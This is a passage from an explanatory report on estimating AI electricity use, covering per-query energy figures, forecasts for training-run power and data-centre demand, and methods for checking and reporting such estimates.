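Existing disclosures can't independently test the estimates, because CLEER uses them for calibration. The Gemini estimates depend even more directly on Google's own figure. Outsiders can't measure how much energy Google's TPUs use, so Sustainable AI Group starts from Google's published chip energy and adjusts it for each model's speed.

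Sustainable AI Group could partly check the matching without the providers' help by treating one of its open models as closed, estimating that model's energy from the others, and comparing the estimate with the measurement. This would show how well the matching works when a provider's set-up resembles the tests, but not whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's set-up resembles them.

### Why a typical query cannot be multiplied up

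Multiplying 0.3 Wh by the number of prompts staff send can give an organisation an inaccurate estimate of its total footprint. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) estimates how far off this calculation would be for Australian universities, using a model of energy use rather than meter readings.

Their model simulates six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, each with its own distribution of prompt and answer lengths. Since the details of closed models are secret, it runs every request on four hypothetical models based on large open ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. It calculates how long Nvidia H200 chips would take to process each request, limited by either their arithmetic or their memory speed, and multiplies that time by power, PUE and an allowance for spare machines.

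The median request used 0.297 Wh, very close to the published figures, but the mean was 0.797 Wh.

| Kind of request | Median (Wh) | Mean (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Long document | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Code completion | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Answer based on retrieved documents | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 | 5.46 |
| All requests | 0.30 | 0.80 |

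The mean is higher because a few requests use far more energy than the rest. The top 10% used 58% of the energy, and the top 1% used 23%. As with Google's median for Gemini, multiplying the median by the number of requests therefore gives too low a total. Garland and Heneghan give the example of a Washington Post article that compared 100 chatbot questions with heating a burrito. At the median, 100 requests use about 30 Wh, but with the mix of requests in their model, the expected total is 80 Wh.

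The Microsoft study has the same gap, although its headline figure is a median. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries use 0.73 GWh of electricity, including a factor of 1.31 for uneven demand, spare machines and the network. Without that factor, the average query uses 0.56 Wh, which is 1.8 times their median of 0.31 Wh.

Counting only the prompts that people type causes a further error, because a single question to an agent can set off many calls to the model that the user never sees. The table shows Garland and Heneghan's results for a university with 20,000 students. The first two rows describe 2026, with students and staff using AI on their own initiative or with the university's support, and the last is a high-use scenario for 2030. The fourth column is the median multiplied by the number of visible prompts.

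| Scenario | Visible prompts | Model calls | Median × prompts | Full model | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, own initiative | 17.2 million | 19.4 million | 5.1 MWh | 17.3 MWh | 70% |
| 2026, with support | 32.1 million | 44.2 million | 9.5 MWh | 53.9 MWh | 82% |
| 2030, high use | 64.6 million | 140.2 million | 19.2 MWh | 287.4 MWh | 93% |

Using the mean and counting every call brings the result to 89% of the full estimate in the first row, but only 65% in the second and 39% in the third, because agents' calls have much longer inputs than the average request. In the 2030 scenario, agents account for 78% of the electricity and ordinary chat for 2%.

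How much of this applies to a real university depends on its mix of requests, which Garland and Heneghan had to assume. They assumed that reasoning makes up 12% to 25% of users' requests and deep problem solving 2% to 10%, and they describe such weights as illustrative. If hardly anyone uses the energy-intensive modes, the tail is shorter and the error smaller. Their uncertainty range for the first scenario is 3.1 to 47.1 MWh, so even the largest of these corrections is no bigger than the uncertainty about how the university uses AI.

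They tested the part of the model that predicts speed. They set its memory efficiency using six of Nvidia's published benchmark results, and its predictions came within a factor of two for 12 of the other 13. They had no energy measurements to compare the model with.

Garland and Heneghan call the closeness of their median to the published figures a plausibility check, because they did not tune the model to those figures. The check is weaker for the Microsoft figure, because they took the assumed server power, the range of PUE values and the factor of 1.31 from the Microsoft study. Some of the agreement therefore comes from shared inputs.

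A university can estimate its total energy use better without waiting for providers to publish more. Where its contracts allow, it can obtain logs of every model call that list the model's name and the number of input, cached and output tokens. It can then apply a separate energy estimate to each kind of token. Otherwise, it can sort a sample of its prompts by task and multiply the number of calls in each group by the group's mean energy per call. The reasoning and agent groups need the largest samples, because a few hundred of those calls can use more electricity than several thousand short chats.

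## Projecting future energy use from compute trends

Grid planners have to commit to new lines and power plants before they know how much electricity AI will use. A large AI data centre can often connect within 12 to 24 months, while generation and transmission usually take three to seven years, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Forecasters therefore take an estimate of current use, with the errors described in earlier sections, and multiply it by a growth rate. They usually derive that rate from another proxy, such as training compute, chip sales or investment, and any error in the rate compounds each year. After five years, a forecast that assumes growth of 2.9 times a year is about four times as high as one that assumes 2.2 times a year.

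### The largest training run and the whole sector

Forecasts for the largest single training run give the power that one site, or a few linked sites, must supply, in gigawatts (GW). Forecasts for the whole data-centre sector give a year's electricity use, in terawatt-hours (TWh). One gigawatt drawn for a full year is 8.76 TWh.

The energy used by a single training run and the total used by AI cannot be calculated from each other alone. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 GWh to train Grok 4 in 2025. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) compares this with the 155 TWh used by all AI-focused data centres that year, of which it is 0.2%. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI's share was 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. Training runs could therefore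 stop growing while total demand continued to rise.

### Dividing compute growth by efficiency and run length

The most detailed forecast for the largest training run is *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, a non-profit research institute for the electricity industry. It projects that the largest run will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, up from about 100 megawatts (MW) in early 2025.

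A run's power is its energy, estimated from compute and chip efficiency as before, divided by its duration. The growth rates follow the same rule:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

At roughly historical rates, compute quadruples in a year, chips become 40% more efficient and runs last 26% longer. Power then grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.27.

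Epoch AI assumed that compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year until 2030, as it had since 2018. Efficiency had improved by 40% a year among nine widely used AI chips and by 26% in a larger set of 47, so Epoch AI took 33% as its lower rate. For its higher rate, 52%, it assumed that developers would also switch from FP16 to FP8, which adds a one-off doubling of efficiency spread over five years. It expected the length of training runs to grow by only 10–20% a year, compared with 26–50% previously, because many runs already last about 100 days and developers want to release new models quickly.

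The table shows the division. The last column multiplies a starting point of 80 MW by five years of growth.

| Case | Compute | Efficiency | Run length | Power growth per year | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | 4.0 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 2.3 | 4.8 GW |
| High efficiency, longer runs | 4.2 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 2.3 | 5.2 GW |
| Middle values | 4.2 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 2.6 | 9.0 GW |
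| Low efficiency, shorter runs | 4.2 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 2.9 | 15.6 GW |

Epoch AI drew thousands of random combinations of the three rates instead of using fixed cases, and got a median of 2.6 and a range of 2.2 to 2.9.

The projection also depends on its starting point. Growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year from 100 MW, the figure in the main text, gives 5 to 21 GW. The published range of 4 to 16 GW matches a start of 80 MW, which the appendix gives as the trend-line value for past runs at the start of 2025. The largest actual run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, drew about 150 MW, and starting there would nearly double the published figures.

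Epoch AI also extrapolated power directly, without splitting it into three trends. The power of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.2 a year since 2018, and would reach about 4 GW in 2030 if that continued. The past power figures are themselves estimates. The one for Grok 3 corresponds to 100,000 H100s at 1,500 watts each, which is the peak capacity a site needs and more than the servers typically draw in training.

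In a separate dataset of large AI computing clusters, growth is slower, at 1.95 times a year. At that rate, the largest run would need only 2.3 GW in 2030. EPRI warns that some of those clusters mainly do scientific computing, so they may be less representative of commercial AI.

### Which trend matters most

The forecast is most sensitive to growth in training compute. The table varies one trend at a time and holds the other two at their middle values.

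| Trend | Range per year | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6 to 4.9 times | 4.2 to 19 GW |
| Efficiency | 1.52 to 1.33 times | 6.4 to 12.5 GW |
| Run length | 1.20 to 1.10 times | 7.3 to 11.2 GW |

The compute range reflects only the statistical uncertainty in the past trend. It doesn't allow for a change in the trend, a change that EPRI considers almost certain by the 2030s because of cost.

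Run length matters more than the table suggests, because it explains most of the difference between the two forecasting methods. If runs kept lengthening by 40% a year, as they have in recent years, power would grow only 2.1-fold a year and the largest run would need 3.4 GW in 2030, slightly less than if power were extrapolated directly. Most of the range above 4 GW therefore depends on runs soon lengthening more slowly while compute keeps growing at the same rate.

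Training compute may not stay on trend if runs stop getting longer. Compute is the speed of the cluster multiplied by the length of the run, so developers would have to expand their clusters faster to keep up the trend. They may instead accept slower growth in compute, in which case power would keep growing at its old rate. For this reason, Epoch AI presents the direct extrapolation as the more cautious forecast.

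Efficiency gains may not reduce power demand. If a developer has a fixed electricity supply, more efficient chips let it do more training with the same power. Dividing compute by hardware efficiency would then predict a saving that doesn't occur.

The assumed doubling of efficiency from FP8 also looks optimistic. FP8 saved only about a quarter of the energy in Yang and Armour's inference measurements. If training saved the same, the higher rate of efficiency improvement would be 41% a year instead of 52%, and the lowest forecast for 2030 would rise from 5.2 to about 7.5 GW.

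### What later data show

Compute has grown faster than the forecast assumed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With the middle values for efficiency and run length, this growth rate would raise the 2030 result from 9 to 21 GW.

Training runs have also lengthened faster, by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. With both newer trends and a 40% efficiency gain, the formula gives growth of 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4), or about 2.6 times a year, the same as the original median.

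The two changes stop cancelling once runs reach their economic limit. Beyond a certain length, a shorter run that starts later and finishes at the same time produces a better model, because it can use newer algorithms and chips. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If compute then kept growing fivefold a year while run length stayed constant, power would have to grow 3.6-fold a year.

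Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a 2.3-fold increase each year. In Epoch AI's list of sites, the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Dividing the growth in capacity by the growth in power gives an efficiency gain of about 43% a year, close to the 40% separately measured on leading chips.

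According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest AI data center by November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That fits EPRI's forecast of 1 to 2 GW for the largest training run by 2028, but the planned growth is only by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Plans that companies haven't announced could raise it.

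These figures describe sites, and a site may run many jobs at once. Outsiders know much less about individual runs. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's database to track the record power draw for a training run, still described it as "over one hundred megawatts" in August 2026. EPRI's growth rates would have taken it to between 280 and 440 MW by then. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, only a quarter more than Grok 3. Either growth slowed after early 2025 or, more likely, developers of larger runs haven't published enough for anyone to estimate them.

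The forecast also doesn't model whether utilities could supply the electricity. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). A 10 GW training run would probably have to spread over several sites linked by fibre-optic cable. Google has already trained models across data centres in different metropolitan areas, so this is more an engineering difficulty than a firm limit.

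### How forecasters project the whole sector

The oldest method takes a past total and scales it by something easier to track, such as internet traffic:

energy in year n = energy in the base year × (1 + growth)ⁿ ÷ (1 + efficiency gain)ⁿ

Forecasters who project energy use from traffic assume that it rises in proportion to traffic, except for an efficiency gain that they have to guess. Suppose data centres use 200 TWh a year and traffic grows by 30% a year. After ten years, the projection is 1,060 TWh if efficiency improves by 10% a year, but 445 TWh if it improves by 20%.

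Some AI forecasts use the same method with computing capacity instead of traffic. EPRI reports that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing 2.3 times a year. Dividing by 1.4, to account for a 40% efficiency gain, gives 64% annual growth in power. Starting from an assumed 10 GW worldwide in 2025, that growth leads to about 120 GW in 2030. Installed capacity is a better basis than traffic because chips need power whatever traffic they carry, but the result still depends on the base-year figure. Epoch AI later put worldwide AI capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, three times EPRI's assumed figure for the year. Growth during the year and a different counting method may each explain some of the difference.

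Other forecasters count equipment:

energy per year = chips in use × power per chip × load factor × 8,760 hours

The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and the building. The load factor is average power draw as a share of capacity. Many sector reports call this utilisation, though it measures power, not computing speed. EPRI cites an estimate that the chips in use in mid-2024 were equivalent to 4 million H100s, which need about 6 GW at 1,500 watts each. They would use 37 TWh a year at a load factor of 70%, or 26 TWh at 50%.

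This method assumes that chips go into service soon after they ship and that forecasters know when owners retire them. It also needs a load factor, which few operators publish. Epoch AI says that large AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. In one table, EPRI's paper converts the same projection of US electricity use, 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, into 45 to 90 GW of capacity with an implied load factor of about 75% to 80%, and into 74 to 132 GW with an implied load factor of 50%.

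A third approach starts from investment. EPRI took the $371 billion that Bloomberg expected the largest cloud companies to spend on AI data centres in 2025, assumed that about half would go on chips, and divided by a price of up to $40,000 per chip. The result is about 5 million chips, which need about 10 GW at 2,000 watts each.

To project further ahead, EPRI assumed that a dollar would keep buying the same amount of power demand, because efficiency was improving 40% a year and performance per dollar was improving at a similar rate, 30%. Epoch AI has since estimated that performance per dollar grows 49% a year. If efficiency still improves 40% a year, each dollar buys about 6% more power demand every year, whereas the earlier rates implied 7% less.

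Forecasters who use investment data can also confuse growth in spending with growth in total capacity. If spending rises by 40% a year, the capacity added each year rises by 40%, but total capacity may grow at a different rate. EPRI describes a calculation that starts from 10 GW, adds 14 GW in 2025 and increases the annual additions by 40% a year, which gives 163 GW by the end of 2029. If total capacity grew by 40% a year instead, it would reach 54 GW. The table in the paper gives 100 GW, which matches neither calculation.

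Finally, forecasters can add up the projects for which developers have announced plans or requested a grid connection, and assume that a certain share will go ahead. The weakness of this method is double counting because, as Xie and colleagues explain, developers often approach several utilities before choosing a site. A company that asks three utilities for 1 GW each and builds once adds 3 GW to the requests. Among wind, solar and storage projects, whose developers have a similar incentive to apply in several places, fewer than a quarter of those in the queue have historically reached operation.

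### The record of past projections

In *Data Centre Energy Use*, Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) reviewed more than 100 publications for 4E, a group of governments working on energy-efficient equipment under the International Energy Agency (IEA). Projections of data centre energy use in 2030 ranged from just over 200 TWh to nearly 8,000 TWh. The highest would be a quarter of all the electricity the world generated in 2025.

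Estimates also varied widely for years that had already passed. For 2020, estimates and projections ran from under 200 to 1,200 TWh, and the highest came from a 2015 paper by Andrae and Edler. The IEA puts the 2020 total at about 270 TWh, less than a quarter of the highest figure.

Kamiya and Coroamă graded studies on their methods and data. All seven studies with the lowest grade had extrapolated from a proxy such as traffic, and their estimates for 2023 ranged from 480 to 2,000 TWh. The 22 studies with higher grades ranged from 190 to 560 TWh. Kamiya and Coroamă used the best studies and the electricity use of 60 large operators to make their own 2023 estimate of 300 to 380 TWh. A study's method was a good predictor of its grade, but its authors' affiliation was not, so industry forecasts were not necessarily worse than academic ones.

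Masanet and colleagues explained in 2020 why extrapolating data-centre electricity use from traffic had failed. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres rose by about 550%, while their electricity use rose by about 6%. Energy per unit of computing therefore fell by about 20% a year, much faster than many forecasters had assumed. Companies had moved work from half-empty server rooms to large cloud data centres, where one machine could do the work of many.

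Many published figures come from a few original sources. Mytton and Ashtine's 2022 review traced 258 estimates from 46 publications. According to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*, the review found only two sources of reliable numbers. These were the US national laboratory at Berkeley and Borderstep, a research institute that publishes mainly in German.

Mytton doubts that AI can repeat the savings of the 2010s, because its developers already use large, efficient data centres. The savings from moving out of old server rooms have largely been made. But other savings are still large, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Scaling up today's electricity use by the expected growth in queries would therefore repeat the mistake made with traffic on a larger scale.

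Projecting from installed chips largely avoids that problem, because chips running at full load use much the same power however many queries they answer. It is less reliable over long periods, when chip sales and prices become hard to predict. Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projections more than five years ahead.

### Current projections

The IEA expects data centres worldwide to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of global electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Mytton summarises the leading US projections.

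| Forecaster | Area | Starting figure | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| IEA, AI-focused data centres only | World | 155 TWh in 2025 | 465 TWh in 2030 |
| Berkeley laboratory | US | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| IEA | US | 183 TWh in 2024 | 426 TWh in 2030 |
| EPRI | US | 177–192 TWh in 2024 | 383–793 TWh in 2030 |

The starting figures agree well but are not fully independent, because the IEA extended the Berkeley researchers' method to the rest of the world. That method counts equipment shipments and applies assumptions about load and PUE, so an error in it could affect both sets of figures. EPRI's 2026 forecast uses existing and announced projects, which Mytton regards as showing where developers want power.

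The IEA's projected total for 2030 has barely changed since its 2025 report, which gave 945 TWh. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* set out three alternatives to that base case. Lift-Off assumes faster adoption of AI, High Efficiency assumes better hardware and software, and Headwinds assumes slower adoption and tighter energy supply. In its 2026 report, the IEA considers the most aggressive near-term growth less likely because of shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment and computer memory, but it sees more room for growth after 2030.

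AI's share of data centre electricity use is much less certain than the total. EPRI's paper, using the IEA's earlier work, puts AI at 15% of the 415 TWh that data centres used in 2024, or about 62 TWh. The IEA's 2026 figures put AI at 155 TWh in 2025 after 50% growth, which implies about 103 TWh for 2024. The IEA may have changed its definition of AI-focused data centres, since the total for 2024 is the same in both reports. Kamiya and Coroamă's range for AI in 2030 was 200 to 400 TWh, below the IEA's current 465 TWh.

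EPRI has greatly raised its projections of data-centre electricity use. In May 2024, its highest case had data centres using 9.1% of US electricity in 2030. That share of 2023 consumption is about 365 TWh, which is less than the lowest case in EPRI's 2026 forecast. McKinsey raised its forecast of US data-centre capacity twice within 2024, and Xie and colleagues use the three versions to show how quickly such forecasts go out of date.

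Extrapolating trends gives even higher totals. Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centres could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if current growth continues. At a load factor of 70%, they would use 613 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use worldwide. Mytton is sceptical of the highest scenarios, because past forecasts have underestimated how strongly cost pushes companies to save energy. But the IEA's figures could be too low, since they imply that electricity use in AI-focused data centres will grow by about 25% a year until 2030, half the 2025 rate.

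An assessor can compare a forecast for the largest training run with a forecast of the sector's total energy use. Suppose the largest run in 2030 needs 9 GW at its peak, averages 70% of that and lasts 200 days, the length EPRI's paper gives for 15% annual growth. It would use about 30 TWh. EPRI quotes a forecast that all training runs that year will need about five times the compute of the largest one, which suggests about 150 TWh, a third of the IEA's AI-focused total. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power, so the two forecasts are compatible. A 16 GW run would raise training to 58% of the total, which would mean that either training takes a much larger share than Epoch AI estimated or the IEA's total is too low.

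Estimates of data centres' total electricity use also depend on what the forecaster counts. S&P Global's figure for 2025 is 788 TWh, about 60% above the IEA's. Our World in Data attributes up to two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes and the IEA leaves out.

### Whether sector totals hide too much

Critics object that sector models reveal little about what the electricity is used for. The IEA's 485 TWh covers email, video streaming and online banking as well as AI, and the "AI-focused" category describes buildings rather than tasks. A planner can't use a model based on chip counts to estimate how much demand would change if users moved from chatbots to agents. That shift could matter a great deal. Our World in Data quotes IEA estimates of 1.1 Wh for a standard request to an agent and about 50 Wh for one that involves reasoning.

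Mytton adds that agents also run searches, databases and other software on ordinary processors, so a forecast that counts only AI chips can miss part of the growth.

Adding up the energy use of individual tasks has a more serious problem, though, because the published figures for a typical query account for little of the total. At 0.3 Wh per query, the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 would correspond to about 170 queries a day for every person on Earth. Most of that electricity must have been used for other work, such as training, experiments, long or complex requests and AI features that run without a user's prompt. A task-based forecast would need an estimate for each of these.

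The equipment-based total is the better guide to how much generating capacity a country needs. It may misjudge the mix of tasks, but it is based on chips that companies have bought and will want to keep busy. Task-based estimates are useful for testing it, for example by estimating how demand would change if reasoning models became twice as common.

Planners deciding where to build need more than a national total. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but 5% in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. Xie and colleagues note that when large sites cluster in one area, errors in predicting their timing and location don't average out as they would across many small customers. Planners also need to know how quickly demand can change, which an annual total doesn't show. The IEA reports that the load of AI servers can swing by more than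 half of their rated capacity within a second.

For local decisions, Xie and colleagues recommend tracking individual projects and updating the forecast as each one passes a milestone toward construction and connection. This separates firm commitments from exploratory enquiries and lets the planner remove a duplicate request as soon as the developer chooses another site.

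## Checking an estimate and reporting it

Assessors can catch many errors in an estimate without help from the developer. The first step is to identify what the estimate is for, because that determines how accurate it has to be.

### Ranking or amount

Energy estimates that are a third of the true value can still help a researcher choose between two image classifiers, as long as the error is similar for both, but a company that used such an estimate in its emissions report would publish a figure that is far too low.

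An assessor who ranks models by a proxy can check how wrong the proxy would have to be to reverse the order. A fivefold gap between two estimates is usually enough to trust the ranking for image models that run in the same way on the same chip. It isn't enough for chatbots, because batch size alone can change the energy per answer by more than a factor of five.

### Comparing with a measured system

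An amount needs a measurement to compare with, ideally from the same kind of chip, number format and load. Some assessors build the comparison into the estimate by starting from one measured system and scaling it. Pachot and Petit (2026), in *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts*, do this for 41 language models, starting from Google's 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini prompt:

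energy per request = 0.24 Wh × (P ÷ 180 billion)^0.95 × (V ÷ 1,990)^0.92

P is the model's number of active parameters, adjusted for features such as the length of text it accepts. V is the number of input tokens plus 1.8 times the number of output tokens. The estimate for a query with 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, run on a model with 90 billion active parameters, is about 0.07 Wh.

Only the 0.24 Wh was measured. Google published neither the model's size nor the median prompt's token count, so the 180 billion parameters and 1,990 tokens are assumptions. If the median prompt involved half as many tokens, every estimate should be nearly twice as high.

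Pachot and Petit also give a low and a high value by changing the two exponents and the adjustments to P. Changing the exponents alone gives 1.7 to 2.7 Wh for a model ten times the assumed size of Google's, which is a narrow range when the model's size is a guess. For a model a tenth of the assumed size of Google's, the low exponent gives a higher result than the high one, so the low value would be below the high value only if the adjustments reversed the order.

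The comparison is fairer for an open model. Pachot and Petit estimate 0.10 Wh per request for Llama 3.1 70B. The batched measurement is 0.08 Wh for the chips alone, or about 0.15 Wh after adding the rest of the data centre. The estimate is close to that total, although the requests may have differed in length.

#### Benchmarks that supply the measurement

Three public benchmarks publish measured energy for AI models, but their results for the same model can differ greatly because they hold different things fixed.

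| Benchmark | What it holds fixed | What varies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | Chip type, a set of inputs for each task, one request at a time | The model | Energy of the chips |
| ML.ENERGY | A set of requests for each task, software like that of commercial services | Model, chip, batch size | Energy of the chips under steady load |
| MLPerf Power | Model, data, required accuracy and, in some tests, a limit on response time | Hardware and software, which the submitter chooses | Power of the whole system, from external meters in most tests |

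AI Energy Score is useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but it tests requests one at a time, so its results don't represent a busy service that batches them. Its figure for Llama 3.1 70B was about 20 times the figure with batching. No single correction factor would fix this, because the energy saved by batching depends on how much memory a model leaves free. In FP16, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, which leaves plenty of room for other users' conversations. A 70-billion-parameter model needs two H100s and leaves only 20 of their 160 gigabytes free. Batching therefore tends to help the smaller model more, so testing single requests understates the gap in energy use between the two.

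Of the three benchmarks, AI Energy Score may be the closest match for an internal chatbot with a handful of users. ML.ENERGY suits a busy service better, if the assessor picks a batch size the service could plausibly reach. MLPerf Power is the best guide to whole servers, but many of its submitters are hardware companies that tune their systems for the test, so ordinary operators' servers will usually be less efficient.

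### Software that reads the power

Assessors who run a model themselves can log its power draw with software. This is more reliable than using the hardware's rated power but less reliable than using a meter. CodeCarbon, the most widely used tool, takes power readings from the processors at short intervals and adds up the energy.

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared it with a basic plug-in energy meter of the kind sold for home use. The computer was a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. A camera photographed the meter's display at the start and end of each test, and software read the digits. Fischer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, repeated every test three times, and compared the meter with two estimates:

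- The ML Emissions Calculator's method, which multiplies running time by the chip's rated power, was between 40% too low and 40% too high.
- CodeCarbon was consistently 20% to 30% too low, because it misses losses in the power supply, cooling fans and other parts.

CodeCarbon's error is less harmful than the rated-power method's because it is nearly the same for every model. It would distort the ratio between two models' energy estimates by about 14% at most. The rated-power method overestimated the energy use of small models and underestimated that of large ones, so it could make the gap between them look less than half its true size.

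The rated-power result also depends on a questionable input, the 300 watts that Fischer took from the ML Emissions Calculator for the graphics card. Nvidia rates the card, an RTX 4090, at 450 watts. The model that used the most power drew 534 watts at the plug. With Nvidia's rating, the estimate for that model would have been 16% too low instead of 44%, but the largest overestimates would have grown from 40% to about 110%.

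Both methods were much less accurate when the models ran on the CPU instead of the GPU. For one classifier, CodeCarbon's error was more than 400 times as large on the CPU. This is partly because Fischer reports error as an absolute difference, and the job used much more energy there.

Multiplying a CodeCarbon reading by 1.25 to 1.43 would correct the bias on that workstation. The factor may not hold for other machines, and it doesn't include a data centre's cooling.

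CodeCarbon also cannot be more accurate than the chips' own sensors. In 2023, Yang, Adámek and Armour tested these sensors on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and found errors of about 5%, whereas Nvidia states an error of 5 watts. On the A100 and H100, the sensor records power for only a quarter of the running time. This matters little for long jobs with steady power, because the gaps average out. The error can be much larger for a job that lasts a few seconds or one whose power rises and falls in step with the sensor. Repeating a short job many times and measuring the total reduces this error.

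Some companies now attach such readings to their compliance records. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard at the bank BNP Paribas that logs the energy used each time staff test an open model. A logged reading is better evidence than a written statement, but it covers only the energy used in the test, not the energy used to train the model.

### Varying each assumption

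The next step is to recalculate the estimate with a plausible low and high value for each assumption to see how much it changes. For Llama 4 Scout's training, measurements of servers running language models suggest a power draw of 5.9 to 7.8 kW per server, which changes the energy by a factor of 1.3. PUE values from 1.09 to 1.56 change it by a factor of 1.4. The carbon intensities of the possible sites differ by a factor of 24, so finding out where Meta trained Scout would improve an emissions estimate more than refining the power figure.

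Utilisation needs an especially wide range if the workload is unfamiliar. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026) quotes measurements of three weather and climate models on H100s. Aurora reached 37.2% of the chip's peak speed, GraphCast 1.03% and SFNO 0.022%. An assessor who assumed the usual 30% would underestimate chip time 29-fold for GraphCast and about 1,400-fold for SFNO.

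The chips spent much of the lost time waiting for data, and SFNO ran 44 times as fast when the testers fed it synthetic data instead. In another project, researchers expect that storing the same data in fewer, larger files will cut a training run from 54 hours to 1.3. This would not change the operation count, so a FLOP-based estimate would miss the whole saving.

Multiplying all the highest values together usually gives too wide a range. If four unrelated assumptions could each be off by a factor of two, the extreme is a 16-fold error. Applying the first section's rule for combining errors to the logarithms instead gives about a fourfold error.

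### Stating the boundary and the range

Readers need to know what an energy figure includes before they can use it. For Scout, an adequate statement would be: "Training used about 5.5 GWh of electricity at the data centre, with a plausible range of 4.0 to 7.6 GWh. The estimate multiplies Meta's reported GPU-hours by the measured power of similar servers and an assumed PUE of 1.2. It excludes experiments, fine-tuning and hardware manufacturing." The range comes from the server power and PUE values above. More decimal places would suggest more precision than the inputs have.

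What an estimate leaves out can matter more than its range. Dainelli and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs were only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller developers. If Meta's shares were similar, Scout's 5.5 GWh would correspond to 24 to 57 GWh of research computing, though some of that work would also have served other models. They also cite a survey of 12 leading weather and climate models, which found compute figures for only the final run of nine models and no figures for the other three.

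Dainelli and colleagues recommend logging every experiment from the first day, since nobody can reliably reconstruct the total afterwards. They also want developers to publish the total next to the figure for the final run.

### Choosing what to divide by

Figures per token, per query and per model measure different things. Life cycle assessment, a standard method for adding up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal, assigns those impacts to a functional unit, which is the service the product provides. A light bulb's might be 1,000 hours of light. Fernandez, Na and colleagues argue in *Position: Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) that AI assessments need a functional unit too. They point out that without one, OpenAI's and Google's energy figures are hard to compare, because nobody knows whether the two companies' prompts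 involve similar work.

Ranking models by energy per correct answer instead of energy per answer can reverse their order. Suppose one model uses 0.2 Wh per answer and gets half its answers right, while another uses 0.3 Wh and gets 90% right. The first uses less energy per answer, but the second uses less per correct answer, about 0.33 Wh against 0.4 Wh.

For a unit of one query, or one batch of queries, Fernandez and colleagues spread the earlier impacts over the model's use:

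impact per query = running the query + (chip time ÷ chip lifespan) × making the chip + (experiments + training) ÷ queries over the model's lifetime

Scout can serve as an example. At the US average carbon intensity, its training caused about 2,160 tonnes of CO2e, plus 76 tonnes for its share of the hardware. If experiments added as much again, the total to spread is about 4,500 tonnes. Suppose that each query uses 0.3 Wh and one second of an H100's time. That comes to 0.12 grams for electricity and 0.004 grams for hardware, so the result depends mainly on how many queries the model ever answers:

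| Queries over the model's lifetime | Training and experiments, per query | Total per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.5 g | 4.6 g |
| 10 billion | 0.45 g | 0.57 g |
| 100 billion | 0.045 g | 0.17 g |
| 1 trillion | 0.0045 g | 0.13 g |

Training and experiments dominate the total until the model has answered about 37 billion queries. Fernandez and colleagues found much the same for OLMo 2 7B, a smaller open model. Its total per query depended heavily on how many queries it answered over its lifetime, until it had answered at least tens of billions of them.

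The method is weak because outsiders rarely know the number of queries. If anyone can download the model, even its developer doesn't know. Fernandez and colleagues reply to such objections that assessors can use averages and public disclosures where data are missing. This is reasonable for the hardware but doesn't make up for the missing query count.

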